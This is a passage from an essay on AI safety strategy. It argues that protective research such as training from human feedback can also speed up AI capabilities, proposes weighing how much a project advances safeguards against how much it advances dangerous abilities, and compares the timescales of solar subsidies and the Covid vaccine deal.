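Some protective research also hastens the danger. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The method improved models' behavior, but it also made ChatGPT possible, which drew heavy investment into the AI race.

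One reasonable way to judge such work is by how much it speeds up safeguards relative to dangerous abilities. If a project brings a safeguard forward by a year and a dangerous ability forward by three months, defenders gain nine months, but they lose time if the project speeds up the ability more. Nobody can measure these effects in advance, and researchers have an incentive to be optimistic about their own projects. Funders could therefore start with work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as protecting its weights from theft, or work that is useful however AI develops, such as making indoor air cleaner.

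Some of this would take a long time. Solar power needed more than a decade of heavy subsidy, and the cleaner cars in Aghion's simulation needed fifteen years of higher fuel prices. Buterin accepted his critics' point for much the same reason, and added a way to pause AI to his philosophy of acceleration. But governments have sometimes redirected industry much faster. In July 2020 the US government promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid vaccine if regulators allowed its use. Regulators allowed it that December, though scientists had already spent decades working on the method behind it.
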